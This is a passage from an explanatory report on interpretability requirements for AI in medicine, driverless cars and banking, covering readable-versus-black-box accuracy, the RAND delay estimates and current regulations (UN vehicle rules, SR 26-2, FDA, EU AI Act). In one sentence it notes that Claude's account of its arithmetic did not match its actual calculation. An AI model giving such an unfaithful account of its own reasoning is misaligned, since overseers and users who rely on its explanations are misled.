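| Challenger model | Separate model, often the same data | Bank staff, over weeks or months | Before a change of model, and during use |
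| Bank validation team | Separate staff, same employer | Senior managers, over weeks or months | Before release, then at intervals |

An explanation can help only if someone has time to use it. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that an arbitration takes 132 seconds on average, compared with 25 for a single reading. That gives a radiologist time to consider why the model flagged a mammogram. Car engineers have to decide in advance which system to trust, so they need to know when each is likely to fail. Bank staff have plenty of time to ask for reasons, but those at JPMorgan accepted a poor one.

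All three fields can also run a new system silently before release, as Mass General Brigham did, and compare its outputs with those of the system or people already doing the job. Developers can then count the cases that both get wrong, but they can't learn how people will respond to the new system. If a silent driving model proposes braking, for example, the car doesn't act on the proposal, so nobody learns what the driver behind would have done.

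## What would the requirement cost in accuracy and delay?

A hospital that insists on a model people can understand may have to accept one that misses more disease. If a regulator keeps driverless cars off the road until their developers understand them, people will keep driving, and crashes by human drivers kill tens of thousands of Americans a year. Either harm can be large, but researchers disagree about how often the requirement causes it.

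### Why a readable model may be just as accurate

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that the requirement would often cause no loss of accuracy. In the paper that presented the three-rule model for predicting rearrest, she calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. She concludes that people who make high-stakes decisions should use inherently interpretable models rather than black boxes with added explanations.

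American courts use a commercial model called COMPAS for the same job as the three rules, and it needs more than 130 facts about each defendant. On records from Broward County in Florida, the rules and COMPAS had similar rates of both kinds of error. The longer form is also more likely to contain mistakes. If staff mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error. But COMPAS is a black box mainly because its owner keeps it secret, so the comparison doesn't show that simple models can match complex ones.

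Better evidence comes from a dataset that the credit-scoring company FICO released in 2018 for a competition, with 23 facts about each borrower. Entrants were supposed to build a black box that predicted default and then explain it. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compares several kinds of model on this dataset.

| Model | Readable? | Correct predictions | AUC |
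|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | No | 69.7% | 0.757 |
| Eight-layer neural network | No | 72.2% | 0.792 |
| Boosted trees | No | 72.3% | 0.789 |
| Support vector machine with a curved boundary | No | 72.7% | 0.799 |
| Logistic regression | Yes | 73.1% | 0.801 |
| Two-layer additive model | Yes | 73.8% | 0.806 |

The scores varied by about two percentage points between parts of the data, so the readable models were at least as good but not clearly better. Even a single decision tree with seven end points was right about 72% of the time.

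### Many models, nearly equal

Rudin's explanation starts from the fact that many different models usually fit a dataset about equally well. Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one killing. A developer defines the set of near-equal models by choosing a tolerance, such as one percentage point, and including every model whose accuracy is within that distance of the best. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes a model that people can read.

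The formal argument's one assumption is that every complex model has a simple one that makes nearly the same predictions. Models can be pictured as points on a map, where those with similar predictions are near each other and those with nearly equal accuracy fill a region. If every point on the map is within a mile of a simple model, a region with room for four separate circles of one-mile radius must contain at least four simple models. A region too small to fit even one such circle might contain none.

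When data are noisier, more models, including some simple ones, reach about the same accuracy, just below the best possible. Whether a borrower repays, for example, depends partly on events that no application form can show, such as a later illness or a lost job. A complex model that fits the old records very closely is partly fitting these chance events, so it does worse on new borrowers.

By this reasoning, a more complex model has much more to gain with photographs, because a photograph of a chair always contains a chair. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) restricts her claim to most noisy problems with tabular data (data in rows and columns) and accepts that very complex neural networks dominate work on images and language.

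D'Amour and colleagues described much the same multiplicity as a danger, because a developer can't tell from test scores which of many equally accurate models to release. Rudin treats it as a chance to pick one that people can check. But these models may reach similar accuracy in different ways. On the FICO data, scrambling one input, an outside estimate of the borrower's risk, raised the boosted trees' error measure by 18% and the additive model's by only 1%. A bank that wants the benefit of the readable model therefore has to use it to make decisions, since keeping it on file as an explanation of the black box would mislead people.

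### How short does a readable model have to be?

Recent comparisons on tabular data mostly support Rudin. Krishnamoorthy (2026), in *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data*, tested a compact readable model on 40 datasets, 16 of them artificial. Its average AUC was within 0.014 of the average for boosted trees, and it had 14 to 28 times fewer components. The explainable boosting machine (EBM), a descendant of the model of curves and charts that Caruana and colleagues used for pneumonia, did slightly better than the compact model. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) ranks the EBM above XGBoost, a widely used black box made of boosted trees, on a set of problems that involve predicting a number. However, a larger model had first helped to choose which pairs of inputs the EBM should combine.

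However, the EBM is much larger than Krishnamoorthy's model. An expert can examine any one of its curves or charts, as Caruana's team did with asthma, but may not be able to keep them all in mind. So when a model has to be short, some of the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability that Rudin calls a myth remains.

Rudin gives a formula that makes a developer state this trade-off openly. Training looks for the model with the lowest value of

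share of training cases it gets wrong + λ × size of the model

where the size might be the number of rules. If λ is 0.01, the developer will give up as much as one percentage point of accuracy on the training data to remove one rule. No calculation can supply the right λ, because it depends on who will read the model and what a mistake costs.

Some data don't suit readable models. Suppose a disease depends on the combined results of three blood tests, and no single test or pair of tests predicts it. A model that adds up one curve per test and one chart per pair can't represent this. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models lose accuracy when such combinations dominate, and Krishnamoorthy's compact model had the same weakness.

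Developers also have to search thoroughly before they conclude that no readable model is good enough. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. For yes-or-no predictions, no method was consistently the best, and a dataset's characteristics were little help in choosing one. Methods that search for the smallest possible model also took much longer to train. That delay matters, but it is small compared with the delay from a trial or a lawsuit.

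A regulator could adopt Rudin's suggestion that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should use a black box if an equally accurate readable model exists. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) predicts that such a rule would leave black boxes few high-stakes uses, if any. But a company could make a half-hearted search and report that it found nothing, and *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) acknowledges that it is hard in practice to prove whether a readable model exists among those of nearly equal accuracy. Rudin's weaker proposal is easier to enforce because it would only require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. Buyers could then judge whether the difference was worth paying for.

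Sometimes a readable model improves accuracy. Rudin worked on predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York, using records that went back to the nineteenth century. Changing the algorithm altered performance by 1% at most. But power engineers who could read the model noticed mistakes in the data, and correcting them improved the predictions much more. This is her own account of one project, though the pneumonia researchers also learned about their data by reading their model.

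### Mammograms

Images are a harder test of Rudin's position. Doctors have long estimated a woman's risk of breast cancer with the Tyrer-Cuzick model, a published formula that uses factors such as her age and family history. Mirai is a neural network that estimates the same risk from the four films of an ordinary screening mammogram. *Are better AI algorithms for breast cancer detection also better at predicting* calls Mirai largely a black box and says it isn't clear why it performs well.

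*AI image analysis as the basis for risk-stratified screening* reports that in a comparison of several models over five years, Mirai had an AUC of 0.67 and Tyrer-Cuzick 0.61. Tyrer-Cuzick may be a weak baseline, though. *Applying artificial intelligence technology to assist with breast cancer diagnosis* describes an earlier study by the researchers who went on to build Mirai. In that study, Tyrer-Cuzick scored 0.62, a logistic regression on standard clinical risk factors scored 0.67, and a neural network that read the mammograms scored 0.68. The logistic regression, which is also a readable model, closed five-sixths of the gap between Tyrer-Cuzick and the neural network. Combining the mammograms with the clinical risk factors raised the AUC to 0.70, so the mammograms contained some information that the risk factors did not, and a logistic regression can't extract that information from the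 pixels.

Some networks are designed so that people can more easily follow how they use an image. Rudin describes one that learns typical parts of each category, such as the head or throat of a particular species of sparrow. It compares parts of a new photograph with these prototypes and adds up the similarities to reach an answer. The comparisons are a faithful explanation because they are the model's actual calculation, and she reports that such networks are about as accurate as the black boxes they came from. But the comparisons show only that the network scored two patches as similar, not why. On an X-ray, the patches might be similar because they show the same disease or because they came from the same scanner. Rudin and others have since built a readable version of Mirai, called AsymMirai, which looks for differences between the left and right breasts. It was almost as accurate as Mirai.

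The black box's advantage may also shrink at a new hospital. Researchers often measure risk models with the concordance index, which is like the AUC but accounts for when each cancer appears. Mirai scored between 0.76 and 0.81 on test sets from the United States, Sweden and Taiwan, according to *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Personalization in Breast Cancer Screening*. In *Validation of the Mirai model for predicting breast cancer risk*, it scored only 0.63 among Mexican women. It scored 0.63 on films from one manufacturer's machines and 0.55 on another's, although chance could explain that difference. These results don't show that a readable model would have done better in Mexico, but they do mean that a hospital should compare the two on its own patients before it gives up readability for a published score.

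### Where no readable equivalent exists

Nobody has built a short list of rules or a sum of curves that can write a radiology report, answer open questions about a patient or recognise a cyclist in a camera image nearly as well as a large neural network. A strict demand for inherently interpretable models would therefore keep language models out of hospitals and rule out any driving system that relies on neural networks for vision. Rudin's rule is less strict, since it forbids a black box only when an interpretable model can perform as well.

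Developers can still make part of the system readable. For example, a language model could pull facts out of a patient's notes, and a readable model could calculate the risk from them. Doctors could then check the facts and the calculation, but not how the language model found the facts or why it missed one. Modular driving systems involve a similar compromise when a black-box perception stage passes a list of objects to a planner with written rules.

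Market prices are tabular and extremely noisy, so Rudin's theory suggests that readable models should predict them almost as well as black boxes do. But a trading firm that wins 51% of equal bets makes twice as much, before costs, as one that wins 50.5%. Traders will therefore pay for gains in accuracy that might be too small to matter in a hospital.

When a readable model is less accurate than a black box, a hospital has to weigh the gap against the risk of a hidden fault in the black box. Suppose the black box finds 88 of every 100 cancers and the readable model finds 85. In a region with 1,000 cancers a year, choosing the readable model means missing 30 more. Now suppose the black box may rely on a shortcut that will fail at this hospital and cut its detection to 60 in 100, while reading the other model has ruled out a similar fault. The readable model is the better choice if the chance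 of that failure is above 3 in 28, or about 11%. External validation on the hospital's own films would reduce that chance and strengthen the case for the black box. The dispute over accuracy is therefore partly about how much doubt remains after good testing.

### The price of waiting for better cars

Even a requirement that costs nothing in accuracy may delay a useful system. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, both at RAND, tried to estimate what delay would cost on American roads. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) sets out two of their scenarios:

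| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at release, compared with human drivers | 10% better | About 90% better |
| Later improvement | About 90% better by 2035 | Already nearly perfect |
| Time until the cars drive 80% of all miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

The late release saves 520,000 fewer lives, or 26,000 for each year of delay. The two scenarios are among 500 in which the researchers varied the assumptions. Their main report, *The Enemy of Good*, compares releasing cars that are 10% safer than human drivers with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Over the long term, waiting did not save more lives in any of the conditions they explored, and sometimes it led to more than half a million additional deaths. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds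 of thousands” of lives* reports that early release was better in nearly all conditions in the short term.

Driverless cars that are only slightly safer than human drivers save few lives themselves. The benefit of releasing them early is that later, safer cars spread sooner. About 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. If driverless cars had covered 10% of the miles that year and been 10% safer than human drivers, they would have saved about 370 lives. If they had covered 80% of the miles and been 90% safer, they would have saved about 26,600.

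That depends on several assumptions. Kalra and Groves (2017) explain in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* that users enter their own figures for how safe driverless cars will be and how fast people will adopt them, since the model doesn't predict either. Users also enter the growth in traffic, the improvement in ordinary cars and whether driverless cars can be upgraded after sale. The early scenario also assumes that wide use makes the cars improve faster, and that the public keeps accepting them after fatal crashes. Kalra warns that a backlash could stop the industry altogether, and she thinks the best time for release is probably between the two scenarios. RAND discloses that her husband co-founded a driverless vehicle company and states that he had no influence on the work.

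Waymo's record weakens one of the arguments against waiting. *The Enemy of Good* says waiting might cause no extra deaths if the cars could improve quickly without widespread use, but calls this implausible. Waymo's cars have since reached an 82% reduction in injury crashes while driving a tiny share of American miles. That record covers city streets and provides little evidence about deaths, but it suggests that a developer can learn more from a small service than the researchers expected.

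### If every car has the same fault

The most important assumption here is that the cars really are 10% safer when they go on sale and only improve from there. An unknown fault shared by every car would make this assumption false. Human drivers make their mistakes separately, so their death rate changes slowly from year to year. A fleet that runs one program can become dangerous everywhere at once, after a faulty update or when it first encounters an unfamiliar kind of weather.

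A small margin of safety leaves little room for a mistake about the system. If a fleet drove 10% of American miles and was 10% safer than people, a fault that raised its death rate to twice the human level would cancel a whole year's lives saved in 33 days. If the fleet were 90% safer when working properly, the same death rate would have to last 173 days to do so.

Defenders of early release can reply that no fault this bad would last 33 days. The fleet would normally be involved in about 9 deaths a day, and a rise to 20 would soon be obvious. The company could then withdraw the cars or undo the update. This works for faults that build up gradually, but not for one that kills many people in a single afternoon. Withdrawal also becomes harder as the fleet grows, because people who have given up their own cars would have no other way to travel.

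Developers who understood the system well enough to find such a fault beforehand could save many lives. By the RAND figures, though, delaying the whole programme by a year would be worthwhile only if the inspection was expected to prevent about 26,000 deaths. That number falls sharply if a small service carries passengers during the inspection, because developers can keep learning and the public can get used to the cars. The RAND study compared release dates by how safe the cars were, and did not consider delaying release in order to understand them.

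### Medicine without mechanisms

Alex London argued in 2019 that doctors have long used treatments without knowing how they work. Besides aspirin, he cites lithium, which doctors have used for half a century to stabilise patients' moods although they are still unsure how it does so. Engineers can explain a bridge's design because they know what holds a bridge up. Medical knowledge is much less complete, so a well-run trial is often more reliable than the theory that led to it.

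The record of drug development supports him. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter development are never approved for any use, and half of those that reach the final stage of trials fail, although researchers usually had a theory of why they should work. One trial tested whether beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A would protect people at high risk of lung cancer. The researchers stopped it early because those who took the supplements had more lung cancer and more deaths than those who did not.

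London also disputes the lesson of the asthma rule. He argues that the model correctly predicted asthmatic patients' risk of dying after receiving the usual care. The mistake was to use that prediction to decide who could safely go without that care. He would let hospitals use a model only for the exact decision on which it has passed a test. That is fair, but the pneumonia researchers noticed the mismatch only because someone had read the rule.

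He calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice", because a less accurate model leaves some patients undiagnosed. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) defend interpretability against this charge in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*. One good reason to defend it is that patients benefit from a diagnosis only if a doctor acts on it correctly. If doctors ignore half the warnings of an accurate black box because they can't tell which to believe, a readable model that finds slightly fewer cases could lead to more treatment. A trial can measure whether doctors would ignore that many warnings.

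### Are human experts any easier to understand?

London's comparison extends to doctors. When a patient is older or sicker than the people in a trial, the doctor has to judge whether the treatment will still work, and may not be able to explain exactly how they made that judgment. The reasons a doctor gives afterwards may not be what produced the decision, just as Claude's account of its arithmetic did not match its calculation. Hospitals trust radiologists' readings without first examining how their brains produced them.

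Doctors are also hard to test. A hospital can run a model on 100,000 old films overnight, but no radiologist could read that many. London points out in *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence* that statistical methods often outperform clinicians at diagnosis and prediction, and that clinicians routinely overestimate their own ability. If a hospital rejects an opaque model and leaves the decision to a less accurate clinician whose reasoning is also opaque, patients get a less accurate decision and understand little more about how it was reached.

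However, people have long experience of how doctors fail. They know that a tired doctor misses more, and that a doctor who can find a tumour won't usually mistake a metal marker for one. Models can fail in ways that no colleague would expect, like the COVID-19 detectors that responded to lettering. A hospital can also question a doctor about a new case, restrict their work or take away their licence. These safeguards don't require a full account of how a doctor thinks, and a hospital that uses an opaque model needs substitutes for them.

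### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

Aspirin tablets have the same active ingredient as they did 50 years ago, but a developer may change an AI model several times a year, and each update means the old trial tested a different product. Regulators could make developers freeze the approved version, but even a frozen model may start to fail when hospitals buy new scanners or doctors change the tests they order, because its inputs have changed. A drug's effect also varies between groups of patients, but it doesn't depend on how a hospital formats its records, as a model's accuracy can.

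Drug trials measure what happens to patients, such as how long they live or how much pain they feel. Developers of medical AI more often report an AUC on stored data, which is closer to a laboratory result than to a trial. Aspirin's success therefore can't justify releasing a model based on its test scores. London agrees, since he asks for trials with outcomes that matter to patients. His argument strongly supports a system like the one in the MASAI trial of breast screening, but offers much less support for the many models that nobody has tested this way.

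A model's fault also appears in every copy. If 1,000 radiologists each miss 5% of cancers, they miss somewhat different ones, so a second radiologist may catch a cancer that the first overlooked. But if 1,000 hospitals run the same model, no copy will flag a cancer that the model can't recognise, and a second opinion from another hospital's copy adds nothing. Drugs are similar in this respect, because a harmful side effect is present in every tablet. Regulators collect reports of side effects after a drug goes on sale, and they could do the same for models' faults. But patients often notice when a drug makes them ill, whereas a woman whose cancer the model missed may not find out for years. Correcting a model's fault is easier than correcting doctors' mistakes, though, because one update can reach every hospital.

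How much these differences matter depends partly on whether a person still makes the decision. Blackman reviewed the arguments on both sides in 2025 and found a compelling case against black boxes that act on their own in medicine, but not against every medical AI system that lacks an explanation. A doctor who can examine the patient may catch the model's errors, though doctors often failed to do so in the experiments with biased models.

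## What do regulators now require in each field?

Regulators in all three fields rely mainly on evidence of performance, and few require developers to show how a model reaches its outputs. The fields differ more in who examines that evidence. In Europe and Japan, a government authority approves each type of vehicle before it goes on sale, while American manufacturers certify their own vehicles. American banks use their own staff to validate models, and the guidance for banks doesn't cover many trading firms. Medical regulators or their appointed assessors review most diagnostic models before sale, though American law exempts some software if doctors can review the basis of its advice.

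### A safety case for driverless cars

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body where governments agree technical rules for vehicles, voted for two sets of rules on automated driving systems. They are the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, according to *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026). UN Regulation 185 is for countries that approve vehicle types and recognise one another's approvals. UN Global Technical Regulation 26 (GTR 26) takes the same approach but also suits countries such as the United States and Canada, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

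Under both, the manufacturer must show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) and GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), from a website that tracks vehicle rules, describe a process with roughly five steps:

1. The manufacturer sets up a safety management system, which is its set of procedures for finding and controlling dangers.
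2. It tests the driving system in simulation, on a closed track and on public roads.
3. It writes a safety case made up of claims, arguments and evidence.
4. An outside reviewer examines the safety case. Under Regulation 185 this is the authority that approves vehicle types, and under GTR 26 it may be an assessor whom the country designates.
5. After release, the manufacturer monitors the vehicles and reports on their safety.

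Suppose a manufacturer claims that its car will stop for someone crossing an unlit road away from a crosswalk. It might argue that the car detects people 80 metres away and needs about 36 metres to stop from 40 mph. Its evidence might be track tests with moving dummies, thousands of simulated crossings, and proof that the simulator's results match those from the track. A reviewer can challenge any part of this, for example by asking whether any dummy was pushing a bicycle. If the system is modular, the manufacturer could also point to a rule that keeps a pedestrian's earlier positions in memory, which Uber's software lacked at Tempe. It would have to rely almost entirely on tests if the car used an end-to-end model.

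The manufacturer chooses its own arguments, so it may offer an explanation of how the model works as evidence but doesn't have to. In GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group explains that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

Road testing alone could hardly prove the claim about a careful driver. If such a driver were involved in half as many deaths per mile as the average American, a fleet would have to drive about 545 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it matches that record. The manufacturer therefore has to argue from other evidence, and the reviewer has to judge how sound the argument is.

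Monitoring can provide some of the missing evidence if near misses predict crashes. GlobalAutoRegs summarises a paper in which the European Commission tested this using data on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from a study of ordinary drivers. The distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with an AUC of 0.883. Near misses are common enough to count early, but a measure that works for human drivers may work less well for software, which makes different mistakes.

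Reviewers will also have to deal with gaps in the rules. British officials found that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no matching instructions for assessing them, and some assessment instructions have no matching requirement. Another British paper considers letting authorities approve a driving system separately from the car, so that a supplier could sell it to several carmakers without repeating the whole assessment. It warns that the supplier might withhold information and that legal responsibility might be unclear.

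### When the driving rules take effect

Regulation 185 isn't yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft on 30 July 2026, and it will be adopted unless more than one-fifth of them object by 30 January 2027. If adopted, it takes effect that day, except in countries that have objected or chosen to wait. A series of workshops on how to apply both sets of rules began on 15 October 2026.

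GTR 26 binds a country only when that country writes it into its own law. China's representative told the drafters that her country's regulation builds on the draft and adds more detailed provisions. The European Union already has approval rules for fully automated vehicles, and it describes the assessment as relying heavily on traffic scenarios.

The American road safety agency, NHTSA (2026), asked for comments on the draft GTR to inform the government's position and any later domestic action. For now, no federal authority has to approve a driving system before a company uses it, although California and some other states require permits. A company needs a federal exemption if its vehicle lacks equipment that the safety standards require, and NHTSA has issued interim guidance on exemptions for commercial use. The agency is also updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving, and the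 new version may include a chapter on safety cases. The comment period on the draft GTR runs until 31 July 2027, so for some time American companies will probably keep deciding for themselves what their safety cases must contain.

### Should end-to-end models have their own rules?

The draft GTR included a statement on the use of AI. Trade groups for carmakers and their suppliers sought to clarify it in a December 2025 paper, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2025). But the duty to write a safety case is the same whether the software consists of hand-written rules or a single trained network.

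The UN forum gave more specific advice in a guidance document it adopted in 2024. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024), the forum recommends validating and assessing AI systems before deployment. It also recommends that no software update significantly change a certified function unless certification resumes. The document isn't binding, and it doesn't explain how an authority should tell whether retraining has changed a function significantly.

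Japan wants to know whether end-to-end models need separate requirements, which suggests that the present rules contain none. It put a plan to the drafting group's meeting in Sydney in October 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, Japan acknowledges that these models can respond flexibly to traffic and cost less to deploy because they depend less on detailed maps. But it is concerned that people can't see how the models make decisions, may not be able to reproduce their behaviour, and may struggle to find the root cause of a crash.

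Japan proposes that the group first identify the issues, then discuss whether they call for specific requirements, and only then consider amendments. The proposal is the clearest sign that a government thinks performance evidence might not be enough for these cars, but it doesn't commit anyone to requiring explanations. Regulators could instead require cars to record enough data for an investigator to replay a crash, which would address two of Japan's concerns without making the model readable.

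The Netherlands prefers to regulate the company, and later that month it proposed that manufacturers have an AI management system alongside those they already need for safety, cybersecurity and software updates. The system would cover how the company collects data, develops and tests models, controls changes and monitors cars on the road. The Dutch want it to follow existing industry standards and to spare authorities from writing AI tests for each product or reapproving the model after every update.

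A process like this could catch several of the faults investigators have found elsewhere. For instance, a company that had to review its training data might notice that nearly all its examples of stopped vehicles came from daytime driving. But a company can follow good procedures and still release a model that relies on a shortcut. Exempting updates from new approval is the riskiest part of the proposal, because two models from the same training procedure can score equally well yet behave differently in unfamiliar conditions. The exemption would be easier to defend if the company had to test each update under changed conditions and show an auditor the results.

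Neither proposal had led to a published decision by early November 2026. The drafting group has been planning a second phase of work for 2026 to 2028. A separate UN group on AI is compiling a list of risks. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the group's draft includes black-box behaviour, distribution shift and insufficient test coverage, with examples of how to manage each, and that the group must submit a formal document in June 2027.

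### American banks after April 2026

In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued SR 11-7. It was the main American guidance on model risk management until 17 April 2026, when the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

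Under both texts, a bank's own validators do most of the checking. They normally finish before the bank first uses a model. SR 26-2 allows earlier use when there is an urgent business need, but the bank should then consider limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. Validators assess whether the design is sound, compare outputs with what happened, and watch for deterioration. They need enough expertise, independence and influence to get a model changed, which the reviewers at JPMorgan in 2012 either lacked or didn't use.

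| | 2011 guidance (SR 11-7) | 2026 guidance (SR 26-2) |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a design is sound | Validators examine the theory, assumptions and supporting evidence | Examining the theory may matter for some models, but interpretability measures or benchmarking may be more practical for others |
| Comparison with other models | Part of ongoing monitoring | Also a way to judge whether the design is sound |
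| Frequency of review | At least once a year | Depends on the model's purpose, method and changes |
| Wording | Mostly what banks "should" do | Mostly descriptions of "sound practice" |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |

The change in the first row matters most for black-box models. A validator can examine the theory behind a bond-pricing formula, but a neural network that predicts loan defaults has no comparable theory. SR 26-2 lets the bank use an interpretability measure instead, or compare the network with another model, so the bank isn't required to investigate how the network works.

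Both alternatives have weaknesses. A chart of SHAP values can be accurate and still reveal little about how the model would treat a slightly different borrower. Benchmarking adds little assurance if both models learned from the same loans, since they may agree only because they share a mistake. SR 26-2 recognises this danger in its description of a bank's total model risk, which includes the effects of common data, assumptions and methods. A careful validator would also consider these effects when choosing a benchmark.

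The OCC was previously more explicit. Its 2021 booklet for examiners defined explainability as how far bank staff reasonably understand an AI system's decisions and how it makes them. For models whose design is hard to evaluate, it called for a judgement on whether the level of explainability suited the use, as Pérez-Cruz and colleagues describe. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) withdrew that booklet along with the 2011 guidance.

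SR 26-2 isn't enforceable, and examiners won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it. This restates a general policy on guidance that the agencies adopted in 2021. The agencies can still act if poor management of model risk breaks the law or amounts to an unsafe or unsound practice. A bank that loses a large sum through an unchecked model can't defend itself by saying the guidance was voluntary, but in that case the examiner acts only after the loss.

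The agencies excluded generative and agentic AI because they consider it new and fast-changing. They still expect banks to use their general risk management to decide what controls such systems need, and in April they announced that they would soon ask for information about banks' use of AI. Until the agencies issue something more specific, banks have the least detailed guidance for the language models that are hardest to understand.

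### Traders outside the bank guidance

SR 26-2 is for banking organisations, mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance doesn't cover hedge funds, firms that trade with their own money, or brokers that don't belong to a banking group, as Knight Capital was. It may cover a trading desk at a large bank, but even there it would miss some of the systems that have caused trouble.

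Its definition of a model excludes software that follows fixed rules and has no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. Knight's order-routing program would probably not have counted as a model, even if a bank had owned it. A language model that trades on a tip would fall under the exclusion for generative AI. Programs that learn to trade by reinforcement learning are harder to classify, because the note in which the agencies exclude "agentic" AI doesn't define the term.

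For firms outside the guidance, the main protection is the American rule on order limits described earlier, which doesn't require anyone to explain a trade. Under the European rules, compliance staff are at least expected to have a general understanding of the algorithms.

### Tiers and waivers for opaque models

Other financial authorities have gone further than the American ones. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates tells firms that a model from an outside supplier isn't fit for purpose unless the firm fully understands it. Read literally, this requirement would rule out almost any large language model. Japan's financial regulator instead accepts that validators may have to use the best information available.

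The rules are usually strictest when a bank uses its own model to calculate how much capital it must hold, because a model that underestimates risk lets the bank hold too little. International standards require these models to be conceptually sound and to predict well, and supervisors may also expect their results to be intuitive. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a Dutch report that AI models may not meet this last expectation even when their estimates are more accurate than a traditional model's.

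Under existing guidelines, a bank gives a complex model a higher risk rating partly because people can't explain it, and a higher rating brings stricter demands for explanation. As a result, the strictest demands apply to the models that are hardest to explain.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose that a bank first sort its models into tiers by how much harm a mistake could do. A tool that summarises internal documents might need little explanation, while one that decides on loans would need much more. The developer of a complex model would also have to justify it by comparing its performance with that of simpler models in varied conditions, much as Rudin suggests.

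A supervisor could then grant a limited waiver to a model that falls short of the explainability standard. The model would have to perform "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones, and the shortfall would have to be small. How risky the use is would also count. In return, the bank would accept safeguards such as:

- frequent tests of whether the model gives stable results, some of them by outsiders
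- continuous monitoring and more human oversight
- a circuit breaker that stops the model in extreme conditions
- readiness to withdraw it quickly if a serious flaw appears

For capital calculations, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest allowing complex models only for certain kinds of risk, or setting a stricter output floor. The floor limits how far a bank's own model can reduce its risk-weighted assets below the figure from the standard formula. If the formula gives $100 billion and the bank's model gives $60 billion, the bank must use $72.5 billion, because the international floor is 72.5%. With an illustrative floor of 85% for AI models, it would have to use $85 billion.

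Like a trading limit, a floor contains the damage from a bad model without anyone having to find the fault, but it also removes part of the reward for a good one. The waiver's weak point is the word "significantly", because a supervisor has to decide how large an improvement justifies how large a gap in understanding, and the paper gives no figures. These are its four authors' views and not yet policy, but they offer a middle course between banning opaque models and accepting them on their test results.

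### Diagnostic models and the FDA

In the United States, software that analyses medical images is a medical device, and its maker normally needs clearance or approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell it. Most AI devices go through the 510(k) process, in which the maker shows that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. For a model that reads X-rays, this usually means showing that it is about as accurate as that product on stored X-rays. The FDA requires stronger clinical evidence for the riskiest devices, but it seldom requires a trial to test whether patients do better.

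In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA recommended that makers describe a model's inputs, architecture and training data, keep the test data separate, and report results for different groups of patients. An FDA reviewer may learn a good deal about how a company built a model, but the company doesn't have to show how the model arrived at any particular diagnosis.

The FDA also lets a maker plan for updates by submitting a change control plan with its application, setting out which changes it intends to make, how it will test them and what could go wrong. For example, the maker might plan to retrain the model on films from a new scanner and release the new version only if it still detects at least 90% of effusions on films from that scanner. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application. This permission is narrower than the Dutch proposal for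 cars, because the regulator sees the intended change and the test for it beforehand.

Understanding has a formal role only in a separate part of American law, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, under which some software that advises health professionals doesn't count as a medical device. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, and it must let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. A program that recommends a drug from a patient's records might qualify if it shows the guideline it followed, but a model that analyses X-rays can't, even if its maker explains it clearly.

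The FDA relaxed its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. It had previously expected exempt software to offer a list of options. It then said it did not intend to enforce the device rules against some software that gives a single recommendation, if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

An explanation can therefore exempt software from FDA review. The exemption makes sense only if doctors can use the explanation to catch errors. In the dermatology study described earlier, physicians who had the right answer usually gave it up when CORA's wrong answer came with a citation that seemed to support it. So exempt software may mislead a doctor who has reviewed its reasons, and the FDA won't have checked how often the software is wrong.

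### Articles 13 to 15 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, comes closer to a general requirement that people understand AI systems. Its main duties apply to systems classed as high-risk, and three of its articles cover what people must know about those systems.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to make them transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it properly. The instructions for use must cover the system's accuracy, known risks and performance for particular groups. They must also describe any features that help to explain the output, but only "where applicable", so a provider may not need to build such features.

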